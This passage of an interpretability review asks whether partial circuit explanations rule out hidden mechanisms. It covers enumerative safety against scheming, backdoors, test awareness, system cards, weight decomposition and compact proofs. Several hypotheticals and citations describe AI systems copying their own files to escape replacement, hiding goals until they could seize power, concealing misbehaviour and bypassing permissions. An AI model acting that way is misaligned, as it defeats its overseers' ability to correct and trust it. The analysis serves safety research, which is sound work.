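*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether faithfulness can identify the better of two rival circuits. The researchers made circuits of equal size by editing known ones, then compared their faithfulness rankings with their behaviour on held-out data. The rankings were sometimes wrong. With zero ablation, the circuits wrongly ranked higher performed about 25 percentage points worse than their rivals on average, both on completing acronyms and on choosing later years. This average covers only the wrongly ranked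 pairs, and the researchers built the rivals deliberately, so it does not show how often ordinary circuit discovery would return the worse circuit.

### Different edges, same computation?

Different circuits can compute the same thing. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers a whole task, because nobody can list every way to phrase it.

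More encouragingly, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that sequence-copying circuits extracted using tokens of one frequency generally worked on tokens of other frequencies, even though the circuits had different edges. The study covered 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between frequencies, which suggests that the circuits perform the same computation. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

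The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because changing a template can alter a prompt much more than changing how common its tokens are. We cannot tell from low overlap alone whether Wu and colleagues' two groups use different mechanisms. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would be a better test.

The 136 pairs of variants also suggest that the overlap between two circuits, meaning the edges they share as a fraction of all the edges in either, is a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even circuits found on two halves of the same dataset had an overlap of only 0.58, so some of the difference between any two circuits comes from the choice of examples.

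### Which circuits transfer?

Protein language models are a clear example of circuits transferring in one direction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, exactly or with a few mutations, so a model can often find the missing amino acid in the other copy.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind this ability in a model called ESM-3. They used exact repeats in random sequences, exact repeats in natural proteins, and approximate repeats in natural proteins. The circuit found on approximate repeats did at least as well on exact repeats as the circuits found on exact repeats, but those circuits did not fully recover the model's performance on approximate repeats.

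On approximate repeats, the model relies heavily on induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy and retrieve the amino acid. The circuit also includes neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which could help the model recognise two segments as copies despite the mutations. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that both kinds of repeat share a core mechanism, but that this mechanism alone is not enough for approximate repeats. Part of the approximate-repeat circuit's advantage may come from its size, since it contains about 17% of the model's components and the others contain about 14%. The researchers also excluded prompts the model got wrong, about a fifth of the approximate repeats.

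Llama's indirect-object circuits follow the same pattern. The circuit found on prompts with three people also works on prompts with two, but the two-person circuit does poorly with three. These cases suggest that a circuit transfers when the prompts used to find it require all the computation that the new prompts require. The prompts with a second "Mary" fail this condition because the original template did not require the model to use the extra edges.

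It can be hard to tell in advance whether prompts meet the condition. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the last of eight boxes scored at least 0.86 on every other position, while the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on the last. The last position seems to engage additional parts of the model, even though asking about it does not look harder than asking about the first.

The study of 32 variants tested whether such differences could be detected automatically by grouping prompts according to which edges mattered on each one. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the circuits found on these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits found on random groups. The method can detect the clearest differences in mechanism, but it is unreliable for one-way failures, which were by far the most common kind.

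## When is a partial explanation still enough to predict behaviour?

The circuits that transferred best came from prompts that already required all the computation needed for the new ones. An explanation can therefore omit much of a model and still predict its answers, as long as the omitted parts don't interfere. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. It can be true that a model uses a certain mechanism on a given input however much of its computation is unexplained, but ruling out another mechanism that would determine its behaviour on other inputs requires knowing about the unexplained part.

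### Presence and absence

A claim that a mechanism is at work is a presence claim, and a claim that nothing else would take over is an absence claim. To support a presence claim, researchers change X inside the model and measure how far the output moves. Since f = g + r,

change in f = change in g + change in r

If the unexplained components do the same thing before and after the change, r cancels out and the effect of X is visible however large r is. (It doesn't cancel if other components react, as when one attention head compensates for another.)

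Suppose a user has hotels booked in Lyon and Nice and asks an AI assistant to cancel the one in Lyon. Let f be the assistant's score for cancelling Lyon minus its score for cancelling Nice. Researchers find a representation of the requested city that contributes 4 to f, and the unexplained remainder contributes 1, so f is 5. When they replace the representation with the one for Nice, it contributes −4, so f drops by 8 to −3 and the assistant cancels the Nice hotel instead. If the remainder had been 6, f would have dropped from 10 to 2, and the assistant would have cancelled Lyon both times. The drop would still have been 8, so the researchers would still be right that the assistant represents the request and that this representation influences its choice.

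Now suppose the researchers want to claim that the assistant will pursue nothing except what the user asks. It reads an email saying that another system will replace it next week, and it could copy its own files to an outside server. Let f now be the score for carrying out the request minus the score for copying the files. The representation of the request again contributes 4. If an unexplained mechanism that was inactive in every earlier test contributes −6, f is −2 and the assistant copies its files. The presence claim remains true, because the representation still exists and still favours the hotel booking, but the researchers had no evidence about r in this situation. To support the absence claim, they would need to know what the unexplained components do, or establish a limit on the size of r in every situation the claim covers.

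Searching a dictionary of features and finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing suspicious is there, because the dictionary may lack features for things the model represents. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had no features for many of the London boroughs that the model knew.

Many useful predictions don't require a full absence claim. To predict that the assistant will cancel the right hotel on ordinary requests, we only need r to stay below 4 on those requests, and a random sample of them can support that. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Wentworth proposed a similar intermediate goal, which is to find a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other variable, so that the rest of the system stops mattering once the small set is known. This would rule out many interactions without giving a full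 mechanistic explanation. Wentworth thought this relationship would have to hold with high precision.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

The best evidence that such variables can predict behaviour off-distribution comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, had answered a question correctly. In two of their five tasks, the model must apply a simple rule to pick the name that occurs only once in a sentence or to decide whether a price lies within a range. Two others require stored knowledge to name a city's country or to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. In the last task, the model is told to pretend that it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user asks which book a passage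 comes from.

For each task, Huang and colleagues took a simple account of the mechanism from earlier research. It contained one or two intermediate variables, such as the country that the model associates with the city. They located each variable by training a matrix Q to pick out a small subspace of the residual stream. Swapping this part of the activation between two prompts should change the answer exactly as the account predicts. If a_base and a_test are the activations on the two prompts, the swap produces

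a_new = (I − QᵀQ) a_base + QᵀQ a_test

where QᵀQ keeps the part inside the subspace and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. For the names task, the subspace had 256 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers treated the rest as background. They fitted Q only on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly.

Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. To predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is correct, they transplant the variable from that prompt into the model's processing of many familiar prompts and measure how often the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt. For example, a prompt might list two cities in Suriname with their country, then ask which country Lima is in, and the model might wrongly answer "Suriname". If the transplanted variable makes the model answer "Peru" on the familiar prompts, something in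 the unexplained remainder must have produced "Suriname", and the method predicts an error.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two common approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations to separate right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the model uses the information the probe picks up. Half of the test answers were wrong. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

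Ordinary methods were competitive on familiar prompts. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. But the probe's score on prices fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. On the names task, rewording the prompt lowered the same kind of probe's score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and it raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows six of these settings.

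| Task | Change | Best ordinary method | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Name that occurs once | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| City's country | Different language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| City's country | Examples all from one country | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice | Extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.772 |

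The margin in the last row is smaller than the variation between the researchers' data splits. The method can also depend on correctly extracting the answer from the model's text. When the researchers compared only the first tokens of the output, the method scored 0.624 on currencies and 0.655 on the reworded Harry Potter request, no better than the ordinary methods.

A further experiment varied how misleading the prompt was. The researchers showed the model two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city in another country. The model was right 89% of the time when the examples came from Vietnam, but only 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUC of one confidence measure fell from 0.903 for Vietnam to 0.693 for Suriname. Counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested, so it still worked when the model was less reliable and people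 most needed a warning.

These results support the view that a partial explanation can be enough for a narrow kind of prediction. Huang and colleagues predicted whether an answer was correct, not what the model would do when its usual mechanism failed. In the hotel example, a similar method might reveal that something other than the request had determined the assistant's action, but it could not have been used to predict that the assistant would copy its files. The method also requires running the model on the new prompt first, so it checks behaviour as it happens rather than forecasting it from the explanation alone.

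The changes to the prompts were mild. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, not Llama's training data, so prompts that are off-distribution for the explanation may still closely resemble that data. They also deliberately chose changes that don't alter the correct way to solve the task. Of the five tasks, the Harry Potter one most resembles a safety instruction, and rewording the request left the method with little or no advantage on it.

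A well-supported claim that a model contains some representation may still be useless for predicting its behaviour. In one study, some representations in early layers strongly affected the model's answers but barely predicted which answers would be right. The researchers think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A feature may also predict behaviour before anyone has shown that it causes anything. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that classify strings of parentheses and found that observational tools could predict their behaviour off-distribution.

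### Reasons to expect a harmless remainder

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on the training data, so it is unlikely to produce a large, finely tuned mechanism that is useful only in situations absent from that data. This is one reason to hope that a partial explanation will be enough. But training data includes rare examples, and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases, which simplification discards. A backdoor that someone deliberately trains into a model also lowers the loss on the examples that contain its trigger, and researchers who explain the model on clean text may never see one of those examples.

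Training also leaves by-products, such as the interference connections between features that never occurred together in Anthropic's sample. Training may not have selected for what these connections would do if both features were active. And if two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, both give the same loss, even if the developers intended only one of them. The hypothetical assistant could have learned to carry out requests in order to give users what they want, or in order to keep itself running. These goals conflict only when it reads the email about its replacement.

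Another reason is that some complex behaviours require many components. To deceive a developer over several weeks, a model would have to plan, keep track of what the developer knows, and tell a consistent story. At least some of the components involved would probably be active on ordinary text too. However, a model can already use such components to write novels, play games and anticipate a reader's questions. A researcher could explain all of them correctly and find no cause for alarm, because the explanation might omit only the trigger that makes the model use them to deceive.

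The part of a network that triggers a behaviour can be small. One MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, for a total of 1,537 of the model's 124 million parameters, or about 0.001%. An explanation that covered 99.99% of the parameters could leave out eight such neurons. A real trigger might need more than eight, particularly if it has to recognise a situation and not just a word. Still, the small size of the unexplained part is better evidence against new abilities than against new uses of old ones. A tiny unexplained part is unlikely to contain extensive knowledge of virology if the model shows none elsewhere, but it might be enough to change when the model outputs knowledge it already has.

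Much of the remainder may also be noise. Small errors with random signs mostly cancel. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 1, because the total grows with the square root of their number. In the hotel example, a remainder of 1 would be too small to matter. But if an unfamiliar input gave all the errors the same sign, they would add up to 100, so the noise is harmless only if the errors remain roughly independent on the new input. Some of the remainder is also not noise. Linear maps can predict part of SAE error, and the errors in the agreement circuit carried information about whether the subject was plural.

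These arguments give some reason to expect that most unexplained components have no dramatic effect on most unfamiliar inputs. They are not enough to support a claim about a particular deployed model, because a single exception could make that claim false.

### Can researchers rule out deception by listing features?

Olah's hope of enumerating all the features in a model is known as enumerative safety. If the list were complete and contained nothing that could support deception, researchers could conclude that the model isn't deceptive. They worry most about scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing goals its developers would reject.

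In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt worried that an explanation of 90% of a model's performance might cover only the parts that were never dangerous. An explanation gets most of its score from basics such as grammar and common phrases, where researchers would least expect to find scheming. Nanda was also fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, and thought it would need to cover about 99.9% of the features before anyone could be confident that a model was safe. This standard differs from the 98–99% of performance that Greenblatt wanted explained, because it counts features rather than loss.

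Another participant objected that there was probably no single threshold. It is more useful to ask how much the evidence should change our minds, given the share of features that researchers have explained. Suppose researchers would recognise a deceptive mechanism anywhere in the explained part and would never raise a false alarm. Let m be the probability that, if the model is deceptive, the mechanism lies in the unexplained part. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds of deception by m.

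If a deceptive mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere in the network's computation, m, the probability that a search would miss it, would equal the unexplained share. With 10% unexplained, a search that found nothing would divide the odds of deception by 10, reducing a 20% probability to about 2.4%. With 0.1% unexplained, it would divide the odds by 1,000, leaving a probability of about 0.025%. But Greenblatt argues that the mechanism is not equally likely to be anywhere. If there is an even chance that it lies in the unexplained 0.1%, finding nothing only halves the odds, and the probability falls from 20% to 11%. The result then depends much less on the size of the unexplained part than on how likely deceptive mechanisms are to be in it.

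The dialogue also raised a problem that would remain even if researchers could explain 100% of a model's computation. They might turn the model into an enormous program in which every variable has a clear meaning and does roughly what one would expect. Unless the program were very cleanly organised, its parts could still combine in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming. For these reasons, one participant doubted that interpretability would ever justify more than a tenfold change in the odds against deception, even if the field did well.

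On a stricter view, an explanation must account for 100% of the loss on all possible inputs. Imagine a system that acts as a helpful assistant except when it could seize power. The statement "it behaves like a helpful assistant" accounts for all of its loss on ordinary data but does not predict the exception. Only the loss on inputs where the system could seize power would reveal the problem, and nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are.

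The usual reply is that this statement only describes the system's behaviour, whereas a human-understandable explanation of how a language model works would be an impressive achievement if it accounted for 99.9% of the loss. Such an explanation would probably include the machinery behind any scheming, since a scheming model would presumably think about its situation on a fair share of ordinary inputs. People who make this reply accept that the missing 0.1% could still be fatal. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to, since a high score can be good evidence of progress without being a guarantee. The reply also depends on the model scheming frequently, so it would not cover a model that reasons about seizing power only after a rare trigger.

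It is much easier to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it is not. The dialogue's participants thought that a successful interpretability method might find inputs on which a model would try to take over, and one such input would be strong evidence of deception. They were less sure how to test whether a method can show that a model is not deceptive. Researchers would have to build scheming models to test it on. If they could insert the scheming only by simple training, it might be much easier to detect than scheming that arose naturally. If they could use any method, they might build models whose scheming the tools miss, even though the tools would have detected scheming that arose naturally.

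### Nanda's change of view

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and argues that testing a model's outputs isn't reliable enough either. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. One difficulty is that researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed it. He recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. He admits that he is not very confident in his forecast, and that large numbers of AI systems doing research could change the outlook.

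One commenter proposed dealing with the unexplained 0.1% of a model by running only the part that researchers understand. If the other 99.9% were enough to do useful work, this would remove any deceptive circuit in the unexplained part. Researchers could then make a claim about what the replacement contains instead of having to show that the original contains no such circuit. The discussion under Nanda's essay raised several problems with this. Another commenter said that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small parts of a model it addressed. An SAE's reconstruction might also carry unexplained information through the exact strengths of its features, or through features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest. Many simple rules that make sense individually might also produce something unexpected together.

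Another commenter thought enumerative safety was a stricter standard than necessary. In his view, a nearly aligned model will either hide its true goals or help its developers correct them, so researchers only need to know whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. A partial explanation could measure that trend without listing every feature. But if a model's deception shifted from explained features to unexplained ones, the measured level would fall while the real level stayed the same. The commenter acknowledged that the problem could become truly hard if his further assumptions were wrong.

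Nanda's later talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case where very little explanation was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, but it often identified them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop identifying the tests as tests, so they became informative again. Nanda argued that near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this success.

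The experiment is evidence that this direction affects how the model behaves in tests. Subtracting one vector cannot establish that the model had no other way of recognising a test. Nanda seems comfortable with this limit. He now considers "say for sure there's no deception" a narrow aim for the field and prefers tasks with measurable results, such as working out whether a model that inserted a security flaw was malicious or confused. He also remains doubtful about how well simple detectors work on unfamiliar inputs. When a commenter asked about probes that had detected deception with 95–99% accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% off-distribution on new generations of models.

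### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, usually published when the model is released. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* reports that Anthropic often uses interpretability tools in its system cards, and that recent cards include claims about what a model believed. According to one card, a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". According to another, a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Taken literally, these are presence claims, because they report that a certain belief was present while the model acted.

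However, readers are likely to conclude also that the model would have refrained if it had not believed the bypass was legitimate. The belief is reassuring only if that is true. This is a prediction about a different situation, and it is wrong if some unexplained mechanism would have led to the bypass anyway.

The same work tested whether activation-reading tools help with such predictions. The researchers built an automated system, CHIVE, that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a model made a coding mistake because a function's parameter names were misleading. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also consult one tool up to five times, either an SAE or one of two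 kinds of model trained to describe activations in words.

None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. The tools sometimes helped, as with the parameter names, but at other times they missed the relevant information or were misleading. Their output usually described the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed, but almost never the causal link between them. Huang and colleagues had better results by changing activations and measuring the effect, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they tested predictions of different things and CHIVE's behaviours had no known mechanism to start from.

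The behaviours in this test were mostly simple, and anyone able to run the model could find the answer by trying the edit. One of the researchers thinks the tools are more promising where such experiments are difficult, such as when judging whether a model avoided serious harm only because it suspected a test. Studying this suspicion is one of the main uses of interpretability in Anthropic's cards. But where experiments are difficult, it is also hardest to check whether the tools are right.

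The researchers conclude that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive. They note that most case studies in the cards do not compare the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. In discussing the cards, they give no figure for how much of the computation the tools left unexplained. That figure is not needed to claim that the model had a certain belief, but claiming that nothing else would have produced the same behaviour requires evidence about the unexplained part, and showing that this part is small would not be enough.

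## Can the leftover be removed, bounded or monitored?

A developer who cannot show that the unexplained part of a model is harmless can divide the model up in a way that leaves less unexplained, prove a limit on the damage the rest could do, or monitor the model in use and raise an alarm when the explanation stops accounting for its behaviour. So far, the strongest guarantees apply only to very small models.

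### Splitting up the weights

A transcoder is a new network that imitates part of the old one, and its reconstruction error is whatever the imitation gets wrong. Adversarial parameter decomposition avoids the imitation by splitting up the model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

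Each product UVᵀ is a simple matrix that measures how far an activation points along one direction, V, and writes that much of another direction, U. The difference term, Δ, is the original weights minus the sum of these products, so adding it to that sum gives the original weights exactly. Δ is a fixed matrix that researchers can apply to any new prompt, unlike an error node, which holds a value recorded on one prompt.

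The researchers split 24 matrices of their four-layer model into 38,912 parts, most of which turned out to do nothing. They did not split the embedding matrix, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters.

A second network predicts the importance of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. Researchers can set parts with an importance of 0 to any combination of strengths between zero and full, and the output should barely change. The difference term, Δ, always counts as unimportant. Nobody can check every combination, so the training tries random strengths and the most damaging ones that a search can find. Further penalties keep Δ small and limit the number of important parts.

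Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output would be easier, but this can miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone moves it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule therefore treats both as important.

The rule also discourages memorisation. Without it, a decomposition could contain one part for each training text, which produces the right output on that text and is switched off everywhere else. This decomposition would reproduce the training data perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with how the model works and would fail on new text. Under the rule, the parts for all the other texts may be switched on too, which would ruin the output. The results suggest that this works. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts,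 the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

### Six parts or 150?

One of their examples shows how much an ordinary ablation can miss. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the word "lost". Six parts alone raise this to 0.895, and adding all the others at random strengths raises it to 0.969. The probability fell below 0.0005, however, after four steps of searching for strengths of the other parts that would damage the prediction. The six parts promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words, so they don't fully explain the prediction even though the first two results suggest they do. When the researchers used the search to decide what to keep, 150 parts remained.

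The short explanation carried over to a similar sentence, but not reliably. When "lady" replaced "princess", the same six parts still gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but this fell to 0.275 when the other parts were set to random strengths. The researchers also found six parts for "The prince lost his crown". These predict "his" even on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

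The longer explanations are also incomplete. The one for the prince sentence has 160 parts, but a damaging choice of strengths for the parts it leaves out still lowers the probability of "his" from the model's 0.512 to 0.383.

Ordinary ablation can also make an essential component look useless. After "<u, v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output parts of one attention layer from the full model cuts this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the explanation, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability at about 1.

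### Does a worst case on familiar text cover unfamiliar text?

The decomposition withstands only a short search. The divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The search also looks for a single set of strengths that does damage across 128 texts at once, so a set chosen for one text could do more damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how well an explanation must withstand a search for cases where it fails. A long enough search may find failures caused by random interference in circuits the model is hardly using, and these would count against an explanation that is right for nearly every practical purpose. They suggest asking which parts a researcher might realistically remove, and on which texts. This standard is sensible for editing a model on known text but less helpful for unfamiliar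 inputs, which a researcher cannot list beforehand.

The search changes the weights but keeps the text familiar, so it can expose mechanisms that are active on familiar text but hidden because they cancel. Finding these is useful because the two parts that add 5 and −5 might add 5 and −1 on a strange prompt. A mechanism that is inactive on all familiar text is much harder to find this way. Suppose a part passes on the output of a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), and x never exceeds 5 on familiar text. The part then contributes 0 at any strength, so it looks unimportant. On a prompt where x is 12, it contributes 2. The search might find this part if weakening other parts happened to push x above 10, but this isn't guaranteed.

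The importance predictions could also fail on unfamiliar text, because the network that makes them was trained on familiar text. Its reported dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has explained how it works. Researchers can check its predictions on a new prompt by changing the strengths of the parts it predicts are unimportant, but only once they have the prompt.

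Δ is the one thing researchers can remove for every input. Running the model on all the simple parts without Δ barely raises the loss, and this reduced model cannot use any computation that depended on Δ, however strange the input. That guarantee does not cover the original model, and researchers still have to explain the remaining parts. A dormant mechanism could be stored in one of those parts just as easily as in Δ.

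### Circuits made of neurons

Reconstruction error also disappears if researchers build circuits from the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a circuit can be small for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position, reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Many had assumed that circuits built from neurons would be too large, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

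Two changes made the circuits this small. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect, treating the model's nonlinear steps as fixed on a given prompt. The final tests used the original model, so this simplification affected only the choice of neurons.

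They also measured completeness by replacing the activations of the 200 neurons with their averages, leaving the other neurons running, and checking how much of the preference for the right verb survived. This differs from the completeness score of an attribution graph. Almost none of the preference survived, which is evidence against a backup mechanism among the other neurons, at least on these prompts.

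The circuit still leaves out nearly all of the model's neurons. The researchers set those neurons to their average activations and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs of sentences per task. The new pairs were built from the same templates, so the test would miss a neuron that matters only on other kinds of text. The circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons, so the score also doesn't show how the attention heads work.

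The remainder of a neuron circuit consists of individual neurons, whereas an SAE's error node combines everything unexplained into a single vector. Failures are therefore easier to diagnose than with an SAE, though no easier to predict. If the circuit fails on a new prompt, a researcher can see which omitted neurons differ from their average activations and restore them one at a time.

In 2025, OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the circuits are easier to read. Making the weights sparser makes the model perform worse, so a developer would have to accept a weaker model. Explaining the sparse model also would not explain a dense model already in use. A circuit for one task leaves out the parts of the model that serve other tasks, so some of the computation is still unexplained, though it should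 be easier to study.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these methods rely on tests, which can miss the input that matters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations to prove a minimum accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which inputs the model treats alike.

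Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and its dimensions give a total of 8,320 weights. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 60 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero left accuracy essentially unchanged.

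The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the input (12, 60, 5, 20) has 60 as its largest number and 20 in last place. The simpler inputs to check have the same largest and last numbers, but fill the other places using only 60, 20 and 12, or only 60, 20 and 5. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on (12, 60, 5, 20). The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers instead of four.

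Even shorter proofs avoid checking the combinations of three. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so these proofs can assume the most harmful values for them. They also replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation and allow for the error.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate number of operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
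| Combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, if the structure assumed by the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs one number for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs. The model and its true accuracy are the same in every row, but proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter and could guarantee less accuracy.

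The drop from 95% to 70% is the extra error that the shorter proof cannot rule out. Gross and colleagues describe the method as a pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts the values that would hurt the model most, rather than averages. The result is therefore a true lower limit on its performance.

A better explanation also gives a tighter limit for a proof of the same length. In the proofs that approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher in models where that pattern accounted for more of the scores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, presents compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. This avoids the dispute about which baseline to use, because the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees are well defined.

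A proof can guarantee much more if it accounts for how two quantities vary together. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be 0 or 10. The score is always 0. A proof that takes the lowest value of each term separately guarantees only that the score is at least −10, because it treats y as 0 in the first term and 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues used a trick to reduce this kind of error. Without it, the 70.2% in the table would have been 34.9%.

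### Structureless noise

Unexplained noise is the main obstacle to making proofs shorter. In the tiny models, one simple pattern dominates the table of attention scores, and the next strongest is about 600 times weaker. The leftover is therefore very small once someone has multiplied out the matrices that produce the table.

A proof could save work by approximating each of those matrices separately instead of multiplying them out. Each approximation leaves a small error, and because nobody can explain how the errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst case. This made the allowance for error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

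In a hypothetical example where each step adds up 100 errors with random signs, the typical error grows about tenfold per step, but the worst case grows a hundredfold. After three steps, the typical error has grown by a factor of about 1,000, but a proof has to allow for a factor of a million. The gap would be much larger over the dozens of layers in a large language model.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem. They suggest replacing strict proofs with estimates that treat the errors as random until someone finds a reason not to. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, studies such estimates. But these estimates assume the typical case, which no longer applies if an unfamiliar input makes the errors line up. A strict proof would have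 allowed for this.

Within its limits, a compact proof avoids most of the problems with unfamiliar inputs. The proof takes in all 16.8 million possible inputs, so none can be new. But its 95.31% guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally common. If some were up to ten times as common as that, the 4.7% outside the guarantee could make up as much as 47% of the inputs the network receives. A user who supplied only those inputs would have no guarantee.

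A proof also needs a precise definition of success. Success is easy to define when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formula for whether a model's answer is honest.

### Later proofs

Researchers have since extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to an MLP, a component that Gross and colleagues' models lacked. The network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. The explanation treats the MLP's neurons as thin boxes that together approximate the area under a curve. Because the curve's height can change only so fast, the researchers could limit the error of each box and obtain a meaningful limit on the MLP's output for all inputs. The work needed to compute this limit grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding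 of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs on networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups, a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a limit on the remainder itself. They work with image models and ask whether a circuit stays close to the full model throughout a small region around a known image. If x is the image, the requirement is

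size of f(z) − g(z) ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of x

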